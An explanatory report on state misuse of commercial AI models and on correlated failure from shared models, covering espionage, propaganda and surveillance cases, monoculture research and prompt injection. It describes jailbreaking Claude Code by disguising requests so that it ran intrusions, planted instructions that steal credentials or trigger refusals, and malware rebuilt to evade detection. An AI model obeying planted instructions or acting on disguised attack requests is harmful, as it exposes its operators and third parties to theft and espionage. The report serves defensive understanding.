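# State exploitation of commercial AI and the risk of many AI systems failing together

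## What does it mean for a state to exploit commercial AI, and for AI failures to be correlated?

A commercial AI system is an AI model, or a product built on one, that a company offers to customers. Examples include the chatbot on a bank's website and the coding assistant that the bank's programmers use. A hostile government can use such a system as a tool or as a way into other people's organisations, and state exploitation of commercial AI covers both. The state actor may be a government body, such as a military intelligence service, or a group that works for a government or with its backing, such as a hacking contractor.

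A second worry is that many organisations depend on the same few AI systems, which can make their failures correlated. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than independent failures would. If a hundred firms rent one model, a single fault can stop them all at once, whereas if each wrote its own software, their faults would mostly occur on different days. Shared systems also bear on the first worry, because a state that wants to do wide damage has good reason to look for whatever its targets share.

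### The layers of a commercial AI system

Suppose a water company buys an assistant that reads maintenance reports and drafts work orders. The assistant is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, that many firms use to build products. The model runs in the data centres of a cloud host, a company that rents out computing. Connecting software carries requests between the model and everything else. It includes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which models reach outside tools such as a web browser or a database. A software firm combines these parts into the product and adds screens, instructions and permissions. The water company then links the product to its files and staff.

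If the assistant also orders the spare parts itself, it is an agent, an AI system that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions. This matters more at a water company than at a bookshop because water is critical infrastructure, a service that a society cannot do without for long, like power, transport, health care and payments. The computers that run the company's pumps and valves are called operational technology. A careful operator keeps the agent away from them through segmentation, which means dividing a network so that a failure in one part cannot reach the others. Here, the office computers would have no network path to the pump controllers.

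How far a failure reaches depends on the layer where it starts. A bug in the assistant hurts the software firm's clients. A power fault at the cloud host can stop every product that runs in the building, including those of competing firms. A flaw in the foundation model appears in every product that uses the model, on any host. The water company may know only the firm that invoices it, and so may not know which host or model it depends on.

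Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Governance* that a small number of mostly closed foundation models lead the market because training data and computing power are so expensive. When many users rely heavily on the same model, supplier or software, the result is called a monoculture. A country would have one if nine in ten of its hospitals used one firm's model to sort patients. The researchers argue that market shares may understate the problem because rival models learn from much of the same data. They point to a 2023 experiment in which one simple class of attack got past the guardrails of all the leading models of the time. Models from different makers may therefore share faults.

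### Customer, attacker, corrupter

A hostile state can exploit a commercial AI model by opening accounts, usually under false names, and using it as any other customer would. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used Claude to spy on Ukrainian and other European government targets. The operator's agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware, and if so, rebuilt it until the products missed it again.

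A state can also attack AI that somebody else runs. The simplest way is to steal an API key, a secret code that lets a program use an AI service and is linked to the account that gets billed. Anthropic reports that criminals stole such keys from software suppliers, and that one of them used a single key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A state could do the same, using the service under someone else's name. Prompt injection goes further because it turns the victim's own AI system against them. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction, invisible to people, for an accounts agent to send its files elsewhere.

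A state can also corrupt what models learn or read. Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model learns something the attacker wants. A propaganda office might publish thousands of near-identical articles in the hope that the next model will train on them. Many assistants also search the web before they answer, so a planted article can mislead them even if no model trains on it. This resembles prompt injection, but the article supplies false information rather than instructions.

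Different people can notice each of these. The model's maker can see a customer's requests and close the account. An organisation that logs what its agents do may catch an attack on them. Poisoned text may sit on the open web for years, and possibly nobody looks for it until a model's answers go wrong.

### Attribution and its grades of confidence

Attribution means establishing who was behind a malicious cyber incident. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes attribution to a machine, to a person, and to the party ultimately responsible, and argues that which kind matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network defender needs the machine's address to block it, a prosecutor needs a person, and a foreign ministry needs to know which government gave the order. Lin notes that law and politics weigh heavily in that last kind of attribution, alongside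 the technical evidence.

In the Russian case, Anthropic names an operator's online handle and says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic is saying that its evidence fits a conclusion others had already reached, which is weaker than an accusation.

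An attack's sophistication used to suggest that a state was behind it, because a long campaign against many victims needed a team of specialists, and states were the most likely to employ one. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal, because a political activist with stolen API keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy each sustained such a campaign with AI help. If Anthropic is right, AI has made attacks both cheaper and harder to attribute.

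Intelligence analysts express doubt on two scales, likelihood and confidence. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. Confidence is a judgement about the number and quality of the sources behind an estimate and the soundness of its reasoning. Analysts may not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from mixing them up.

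Analysts still mix up likelihood and confidence. A study from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019, found that most agencies graded confidence as high, moderate or low but disagreed on the criteria, which the directive had never defined. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. The two scales are also not fully separate, because an analyst with poor evidence should not be nearly certain. The study's example of a nonsensical judgement is one made with low confidence that an imaginary country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

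Private firms write their own definitions of confidence levels. Sophos, a British security company, generally uses high confidence to mean consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Sophos adds that a high-confidence judgement can still be wrong.

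In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its announcement of the best-known case so far, Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against roughly thirty targets. The first version of the full report, published with the announcement, omitted the confidence level and called the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Neither text sets out the evidence for the attribution. Anthropic had the account records and was well placed to judge, but outsiders cannot check its judgement, and firms have no shared standard for "high confidence".

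### Common shock, contagion and coincidence

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, offer a way to put a number on correlated failure. Take the share of cases in which every system fails, and divide it by the share to expect if the systems failed independently:

H = P(all *k* systems fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

where pᵢ is the failure rate of system *i*. Say three systems each fail in 10 per cent of cases. Independent failures would coincide in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one case in a thousand. If all three in fact fail together in 20 cases in a thousand, H is 20. A value of 1 means no more joint failure than independence predicts. The measure was made for job applicants whom every employer's software rejects, but the same division works for days on which every supplier is down.

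A high H shows that something ties the failures together. It does not show what.

In a **common shock**, one cause makes many systems fail at once because they have something in common, such as the same model or similar training data. For example, if a model's maker ships a faulty update, a hospital's scheduling, a bank's call centre and a railway's timetable assistant could all stop the same morning. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of one widely adopted model from the synchronised failure of several models with similar training data or designs, as when many trading firms' models all sell in the same falling market.

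**Contagion** is failure that spreads from one system to the next through a connection between them. In one criminal case that Anthropic reports, attackers breached a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The customers were exposed through their link to the provider, whether or not they shared a flaw.

Unrelated failures sometimes coincide, and more often than most people expect. If 23 independent systems each fail on one random day a year, the chance that at least two fail on the same day is slightly over one half. Two outages in one day are therefore weak evidence of a link, though ten in one day would be very strong evidence.

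Real incidents can fit more than one of these categories. The 200 customers could fairly describe their breach as a common shock, since they all used one provider. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Cutting connections can stop contagion but doesn't fix a flaw that every system already contains. A hostile state can also time its attacks to hit unrelated targets together, which an observer could mistake for a common shock or bad luck.

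### When joint failure becomes a systemic crisis

Joint failure becomes a systemic crisis when a whole service or sector breaks down and its undamaged parts cannot make up for the loss. Suppose a region has ten hospitals, each with 100 beds and 80 patients, and patients can move freely between them. If two hospitals close, the other eight have exactly enough beds for all 800 patients. If a third closes, 100 patients have no bed. Three closures spread over a year would cause trouble but no crisis if each hospital reopened before the next one closed. Three closures in one night would exceed what the region can absorb. Correlation therefore matters even when the average failure rate stays the same, and the amount of spare capacity matters as much as the number of failures.

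Hacker and colleagues define systemic risk as the risk of breakdown in an entire system, as opposed to its parts, a standard definition that grew out of the study of the bank runs of the 1930s. They identify four features of such a risk, drawn from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the damage, collective harm greater than the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections that let harm spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

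European law uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The EU's AI Act ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models. It covers risks that could significantly affect the European market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale to products built on the models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it places extra duties on the makers of models with systemic risk. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

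The Act's sense of systemic risk is broader than the banking sense, because no system has to break down. A model that helped a terrorist group make a weapon could carry systemic risk under the Act while every bank and hospital kept working. The Act's sense is also narrower, because it covers only the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues object that this excludes a modest model deep inside critical infrastructure, even though it may endanger a whole sector. This is a serious gap for shared failure, because the risk depends on how many organisations rely on a model, and the size of the model's training run is a poor guide to that.

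### Where the worry about monoculture came from

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a region that plants a single crop. In 2003 Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied the comparison to software, arguing that the dominance of Microsoft's products left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without an attack or accident. In their model, two firms hire in turn from one pool of candidates, and each can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same errors, instead of the top remaining candidate from an independent ranking. They prove that, under two fairly natural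 conditions, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm gains by adopting, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues extended the idea from identical algorithms to systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model.

Their experiments supported only part of it. Sharing training data reliably led systems to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small final layer produced more uniform outcomes than adjusting the whole model. Krishnan and colleagues adapted a separate copy of Meta's Llama 2 to hiring data from each of eight American firms. In their preliminary results, the copies tended to reject the same suitable people, while simpler statistical models of similar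 accuracy did not. Both teams used models that are small and old by today's standards. Both also studied individual decisions, so their findings may not hold for outages and attacks.

Raghavan has since grown less worried. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They respond to the fear that a shared algorithm will lock people out of work by arguing that if 90 firms have one job each and 100 people apply, ten go without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. They grant that many independent algorithms explore more and so learn more, but argue that a single system that pools all their information can do as well or better, if it can be built.

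That is a strong reply about hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The total harm from outages is not fixed, because a shared fault can take down one hospital or all ten. Their point that a single algorithm is easier to inspect for discrimination than ninety different ones does carry over. A defender who finds a flaw in a shared model can repair it for every user at once, if they find it before an attacker does.

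## What have state actors done with commercial AI models so far?

In most documented cases, state actors have used commercial AI models as customers of the companies that run them, for espionage, propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents. Most of the evidence comes from those companies, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI. Since autumn 2026, government agencies that deal with the victims have also provided evidence.

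### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002 (GTG is short for "Generative Threat Group"). The campaign's roughly thirty targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

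The group chose the targets and built a framework that ran Claude Code with little supervision. It got past the model's safeguards by disguising the purpose of its requests. Claude then surveyed each target's systems, picked out the most valuable databases, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Where this worked, Claude collected passwords, copied private data and sorted it by intelligence value. Finally, Claude wrote up what it had found so the group could plan its next steps.

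Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack. The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what it counted. If it counted actions, a program that sends several requests a second will account for most of them in any campaign. People's small share of the work included choosing the targets.

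The campaign breached only a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic first gave the campaign's speed as "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Outside security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses and file signatures that attackers leave behind. Defenders use these to search their records for the same intruder, and other investigators use them to test an attribution. The objection doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated, and the company says it notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. But without the indicators, the public has only Anthropic's account of how many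 breaches occurred and how much of the work AI did.

### Russian espionage against Ukraine

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was run by the Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard more cautiously than it linked the 2025 campaign to China, but this case has more outside support. Anthropic published indicators for it, and Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026.

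The group planned, scouted or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. These included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. Within several days it had worked out the product's design, parts and suppliers, and learned details of an unannounced product. It also broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which gave it a route to the phones and laptops of officials and drone makers who stayed there.

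The group stole far more in this campaign than attackers are known to have stolen in the 2025 one. It took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology agency in North Africa.

The group used AI at every stage, from drawing up target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People made each targeting decision and refined the automated workflows. A few scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen access to accounts, ran without human involvement. Anthropic doesn't give a percentage for AI's share of the work.

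### Chinese students with about fifty targets

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of the two had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at QiAnXin, another Chinese security company.

The team targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data in bulk from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents searched for flaws in security products and network equipment while the operators were away. In one month, one such workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does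 not yet know about. Another thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including American military and government web pages.

The team's tie to the Chinese state is uncertain. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the material it collected matched state intelligence priorities, but names no agency that directed or paid for it. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes the operation as "an exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". The choice of victims is also odd for a foreign intelligence service, because the automated scouting reached governments around the world but the hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China. The operators could have been contractors, students building a record to impress employers, or people who meant to sell the flaws they found.

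### Propaganda with and without an audience

Four of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report had ties to a government. The company grades each operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to compare such campaigns. It runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six.

The operation with the highest grade, Category Four, took place in the Central African Republic. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce daily material with pro-Russian and anti-French talking points for a local radio station. Anthropic links this person to an influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, and believes Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of that branch in late 2023. Claude also handled much of the station's office work. It drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president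 and to Russia, and recommended which staff to keep or fire. When asked to name real people as militants, which could have exposed them to arrest or worse, Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

Anthropic assessed with high confidence that four other users supplied material to Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. It could match some of Claude's output to published work. One Telegram post had drawn about 2,000 views, and another text had been broadcast. Three Iranian accounts belonged to people working within or for named state propaganda institutions. They used Claude mainly for planning documents, databases of targets and invented personas, and reached Category Three.

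Anthropic also linked an operation, again with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony, with no mention of the Emirates, for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic says in its summary of trends that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the Council, but in its account of the case it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

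OpenAI described two similar operations in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026. The Russian one, which OpenAI called "Dark Clark", ran a supposed research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The centre's local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their original research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to forge leaked documents. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

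The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Operatives in the two campaigns claimed in internal reports that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that one story had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Because the operatives had reason to exaggerate to their superiors, OpenAI assessed the campaigns' impact itself. It found that stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than posts from fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

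Anthropic also found that most of the content it discovered drew little or no real engagement, and that the content with the widest reach was broadcast by state media. Lack of an audience seems to have been the main limit on these campaigns, and a chatbot doesn't supply one. Anthropic stopped several campaigns before they could build a following, so some might have done better with more time.

### Surveillance and military work

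The surveillance cases show the most routine use of commercial AI by governments, though they get less attention than the hacking cases. Anthropic describes the following operations, with varying confidence about who ran them.

| Operation | Anthropic's attribution | Use of Claude and known result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghur armed units in Syria | Aligned with the Chinese government; low confidence that a contractor ran it | Profiles of people in over 100 WhatsApp groups, then live conversations with targets; no confirmed recruit |
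| Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Aligned with the Chinese government; no confidence level | One office did work that once took many teams of analysts |
| "Stability maintenance" in China | Linked to city police and state security bodies; no confidence level | Daily briefings on dissidents, ten private citizens marked for "control", and the route of a march in Vancouver |
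| Monitoring of foreign news and dissidents | Medium confidence: a contractor with Chinese government clients | Automated briefings from 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| Profiling of Iranians at home and abroad | High confidence: linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies | Analysis of 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 opposition accounts; a browser extension that harvested identities |
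| National interception platform in Mali | Likely an independent consultant working with state intelligence | A platform in service that covers about 25 million SIM cards |

The two contractor cases show one reason state actors are hard to count. A private firm that bids for police work leaves much the same traces as a police force that does the work itself, and in both cases the work is for a government.

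Some users did military work. A researcher in China with links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences and other institutions used Claude to build software for planning how to jam radar and suppress air defences. Midway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. An actor linked to Iran used public photographs, ship transponder data and similar sources to compile handbooks for targeting American naval forces. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the software or the handbooks in combat.

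### Evidence from Google and from governments

Other sources confirm that state actors use more than Claude and ChatGPT. In September 2026, Google's threat analysts warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). By November, Google had found an AI hacking tool in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Google also described Chinese and North Korean hackers who used AI platforms to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). The same month, Axios wrote that state-backed hackers were "finding new ways to wage war at remarkable speed and scale" (Sabin, 2026, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous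 cyber warfare*).

The most serious case so far became public on 4 December 2026, when the New York Times reported that American officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several US government agencies. The affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers used Artex, a tool that automates attacks and lets users target many organisations at once. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The attribution to China is a suspicion that officials voiced to a newspaper, so it is weaker than a formal accusation.

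A tool like Artex is a framework that issues instructions and tracks results, but it needs a language model to do the reasoning. The attackers may use a commercial model through a reseller, or download a model and run it themselves. AI companies can therefore miss some or all of the activity in cases like this.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor did with AI than it would have done without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Nobody can observe what the same actor would have done without AI, and Anthropic's evidence is a judgement about what such work used to require.

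The evidence that AI makes attackers faster is the most direct. No human team sends several requests a second for long, and GTG-20006 could rebuild malware without waiting for a programmer. Spies used to have to spend time on new tools once a security company learned to recognise their old ones. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", replace their tools faster than defenders can detect them. That qualification is fair, because Anthropic doesn't report how often GTG-20006's rebuilt malware succeeded.

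The number of people involved is a better measure of how AI affects the scale of state operations than the number of targets. GTG-1002 tried to breach about thirty targets and succeeded with a few, but spies ran wide campaigns long before they had AI. A single consultant built Mali's interception platform with Claude doing most of the engineering, and one Chinese office used Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. For a security service that already has the data but too few analysts, needing fewer people may matter more than any new way of breaking into computers.

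Depth means an actor can do something it previously lacked the skill to do. The recruitment operation in Syria is a clear example, because its operator knew no Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. GTG-10007's search for unknown flaws may be another example, though students of computer security could presumably have found some of those flaws without help.

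### Faster and cheaper, but familiar

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI frameworks. These frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run, but the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC also found the frameworks noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might be stealthier.

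The companies mostly agree with this. Anthropic says that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, and lists stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing among the usual methods. It also says that the change is in the cost of attacks. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point on 3 November, saying that the risk was rising "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find at scale, as Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

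The NCSC describes noisy attacks on known weaknesses, while Anthropic describes Russian malware that changed until security products missed it and Chinese agents that found zero-days. Both descriptions can be accurate. The NCSC hears about attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and these are more likely to be noisy. Anthropic can see an operator preparing an attack that no victim has yet detected. Many of the attackers behind the recent British incidents also used ready-made frameworks, whereas GTG-20006 built its own tools.

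The NCSC's reassurance that good practice stops nearly everything also has a limit, because some organisations don't follow good practice. A hospital or town council with an old, badly maintained network may have escaped attack because nobody thought it worth the effort. If an attack takes almost no effort, such targets become worthwhile, and the number of victims can rise without any new methods of attack.

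The agency's warnings have since become stronger. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), said AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which says that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The November judgement describes attacks that had already happened, many of which used cheap models, so it is a weaker guide to what states could do with better ones.

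### What company reports leave out

A company can report only the misuse it finds. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample is large, but it includes only users whom the company's safeguards or investigators had caught.

The cases that companies catch probably make state actors look clumsier than they are. The Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversations with Claude, which a disciplined intelligence officer would not do. Suppose that careless and careful state users are equally common, and that a company catches half of the careless ones but only one in twenty of the careful ones. Careful users would then make up only about 9 per cent of the cases it finds.

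Some of the known cases nearly escaped notice. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the mercenary group. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied with requests across many sessions before anyone intervened. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, so their proportions don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, all the misuse involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos classes, so the report doesn't show what states could do with Anthropic's strongest models.

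AI companies also have a commercial interest in how these reports are received, because a story about a vigilant company stopping spies from using its powerful model is good advertising. But the reports also contain embarrassing admissions, such as safeguards that failed and a weapons researcher who worked through twelve versions of their software. The details of what happened on a company's platform deserve more trust than its broad claims about a new era in cyber warfare, because the company has account records of what happened, while the broad claims are its interpretation.

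The largest gap concerns models that nobody outside the attacker's organisation can observe. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open model, whose maker publishes its internal parameters, and run it privately. No provider can then see the requests or close the account. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, raises this problem in *Dark models* (2026), which argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

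Some state projects already use both commercial and private models. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario connected the planning software to a model on an internal network. In Mali, Claude helped write the interception platform, but the finished system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the consultant's account. If more states do this, companies could report fewer state cases each year even as the real number grows.

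## How can attackers turn AI systems against the people who run them?

In the cases described so far, state actors were mostly customers who used AI against others. An attacker can also target AI that the victim already runs, by feeding it instructions, stealing its keys or tampering with the software that connects it to other systems. Criminals carried out the best-documented attacks of this kind, and public evidence of state involvement is limited.

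### Why a deployed agent is worth attacking

An agent becomes an attractive target when it reads material from strangers, holds credentials and can act. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let people or software into a system. Suppose a water company's agent reads emails from suppliers, has a login for the purchasing system and can place orders. Anyone can email the agent, and an attacker who gets it to follow instructions in an email doesn't need to break into the purchasing system, because the agent is already logged in. The system's records would show an ordinary order from an authorised account.

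Taking away one of these abilities removes much of the risk. If the agent had no credentials, a malicious email could do little more than distort a summary. If it read only the company's own records, an outsider would have no easy way to reach it. But companies buy agents for the combination, since an assistant that can't open the supplier's email or place the order saves little work.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

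A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a user asks it to summarise a supplier's email, that sequence includes the developer's rules, the user's request and the email. Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data, and can train the model to give less weight to instructions inside the markers. This training makes the model less likely to follow those instructions, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them. The model has to use the email's content to summarise it, and there is no hard boundary between using that content and obeying instructions in it.

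Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Programmers can now send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text.

Planted text can also exploit a model's safety training. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that a group called UAC-0099 had put a comment in a malicious script asking for help with making a nuclear weapon, according to The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026). The comment does nothing when the script runs, but is meant to make an AI tool examining the script refuse to continue before analysing the malicious part. Researchers had found a similar trick in Python packages in June 2026. Socket,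 another security company, said the trick could disrupt scanners that pass the start of a file to a model without clearly isolating it as untrusted.

UAC-0099 used the script against a target in Ukraine and has previously gone after the transport and energy sectors. ESET calls the group "Russia-aligned", which is a weaker label than "state-sponsored" because it means that the group serves Russia's interests, not necessarily that Russia directs it. ESET's description of what the comment was meant to do is not evidence that it ever stopped an analysis.

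Legitimate businesses have planted instructions too. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud host, had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. It said this was meant to prevent abuse and that it would stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). Nothing suggests that the Chinese government was involved. The episode shows that a service can send instructions to the agents that use it without their owners' consent.

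### How well defences hold

In one recent set of tests, defenders used prompt injection against attackers. They planted deceptive prompts, nicknamed "context bombs", that led the attackers' AI agents to decoys and dead ends. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported that the prompts cut the agents' success by up to 91 per cent and made each successful attack 23 times as expensive. If an agent would otherwise have succeeded in 50 attacks out of 100, a 91 per cent cut would leave it with four or five.

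The same result should worry anyone who runs an agent, because it means that text an agent comes across can seriously disrupt its work. The 91 per cent can't be taken as a failure rate for commercial agents, because it is a best case and a bank would presumably protect its agent more than a criminal does. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use this technique against agents.

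Some defences try to make the model harder to fool, through training or through filters that screen incoming text. These lower the success rate but don't bring it to zero, and an attacker can usually try again. If a defence stops 99 attempts in 100, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent. If one wording fails, similar ones will often fail too, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. If an agent reads email from the public, attackers can make a great many attempts with little effort.

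Other defences limit what a fooled model can do. A company can keep keys where the agent can't read them, give the agent access to only one supplier's records, or require a person to approve each payment. These limits hold even when the model misjudges an email, so they are safer to rely on. But each approval takes up staff time that the agent was supposed to save, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

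### GTG-50020 and the thirty AI companies

The best-documented case of prompt injection used to steal credentials involves a Russian-speaking criminal actor that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The actor previously broke into hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. In one intrusion, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale.

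GTG-50020 then targeted the AI industry, including a vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox, an enclosed environment for running tests. The actor put malicious instructions into the sandbox and used them to extract the credentials stored there, including the production keys that the vendor's live products used for several AI providers. Because those keys also worked outside the sandbox, the enclosure gave very little protection.

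The actor's tools automatically switched to the stolen keys, and the actor kept attacking the vendor and unrelated targets at the same time. In a follow-on campaign, it attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing one route that had worked with small changes for each target. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the thirty lost credentials.

GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems and that the stolen keys all came from customers. The weak point was therefore a smaller company with privileged access to several large ones. An attacker interested in unreleased models might well target such a company again, because vendors that test or resell AI often have wider access than ordinary customers and fewer people to guard it.

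### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic lists three things a thief gains from stolen AI credentials. The thief can sell them, often to unauthorised resellers who supply people barred from buying directly. The thief can also use them to get computing power at the owner's expense, and to hide their own identity, because the AI company records the owner as the customer.

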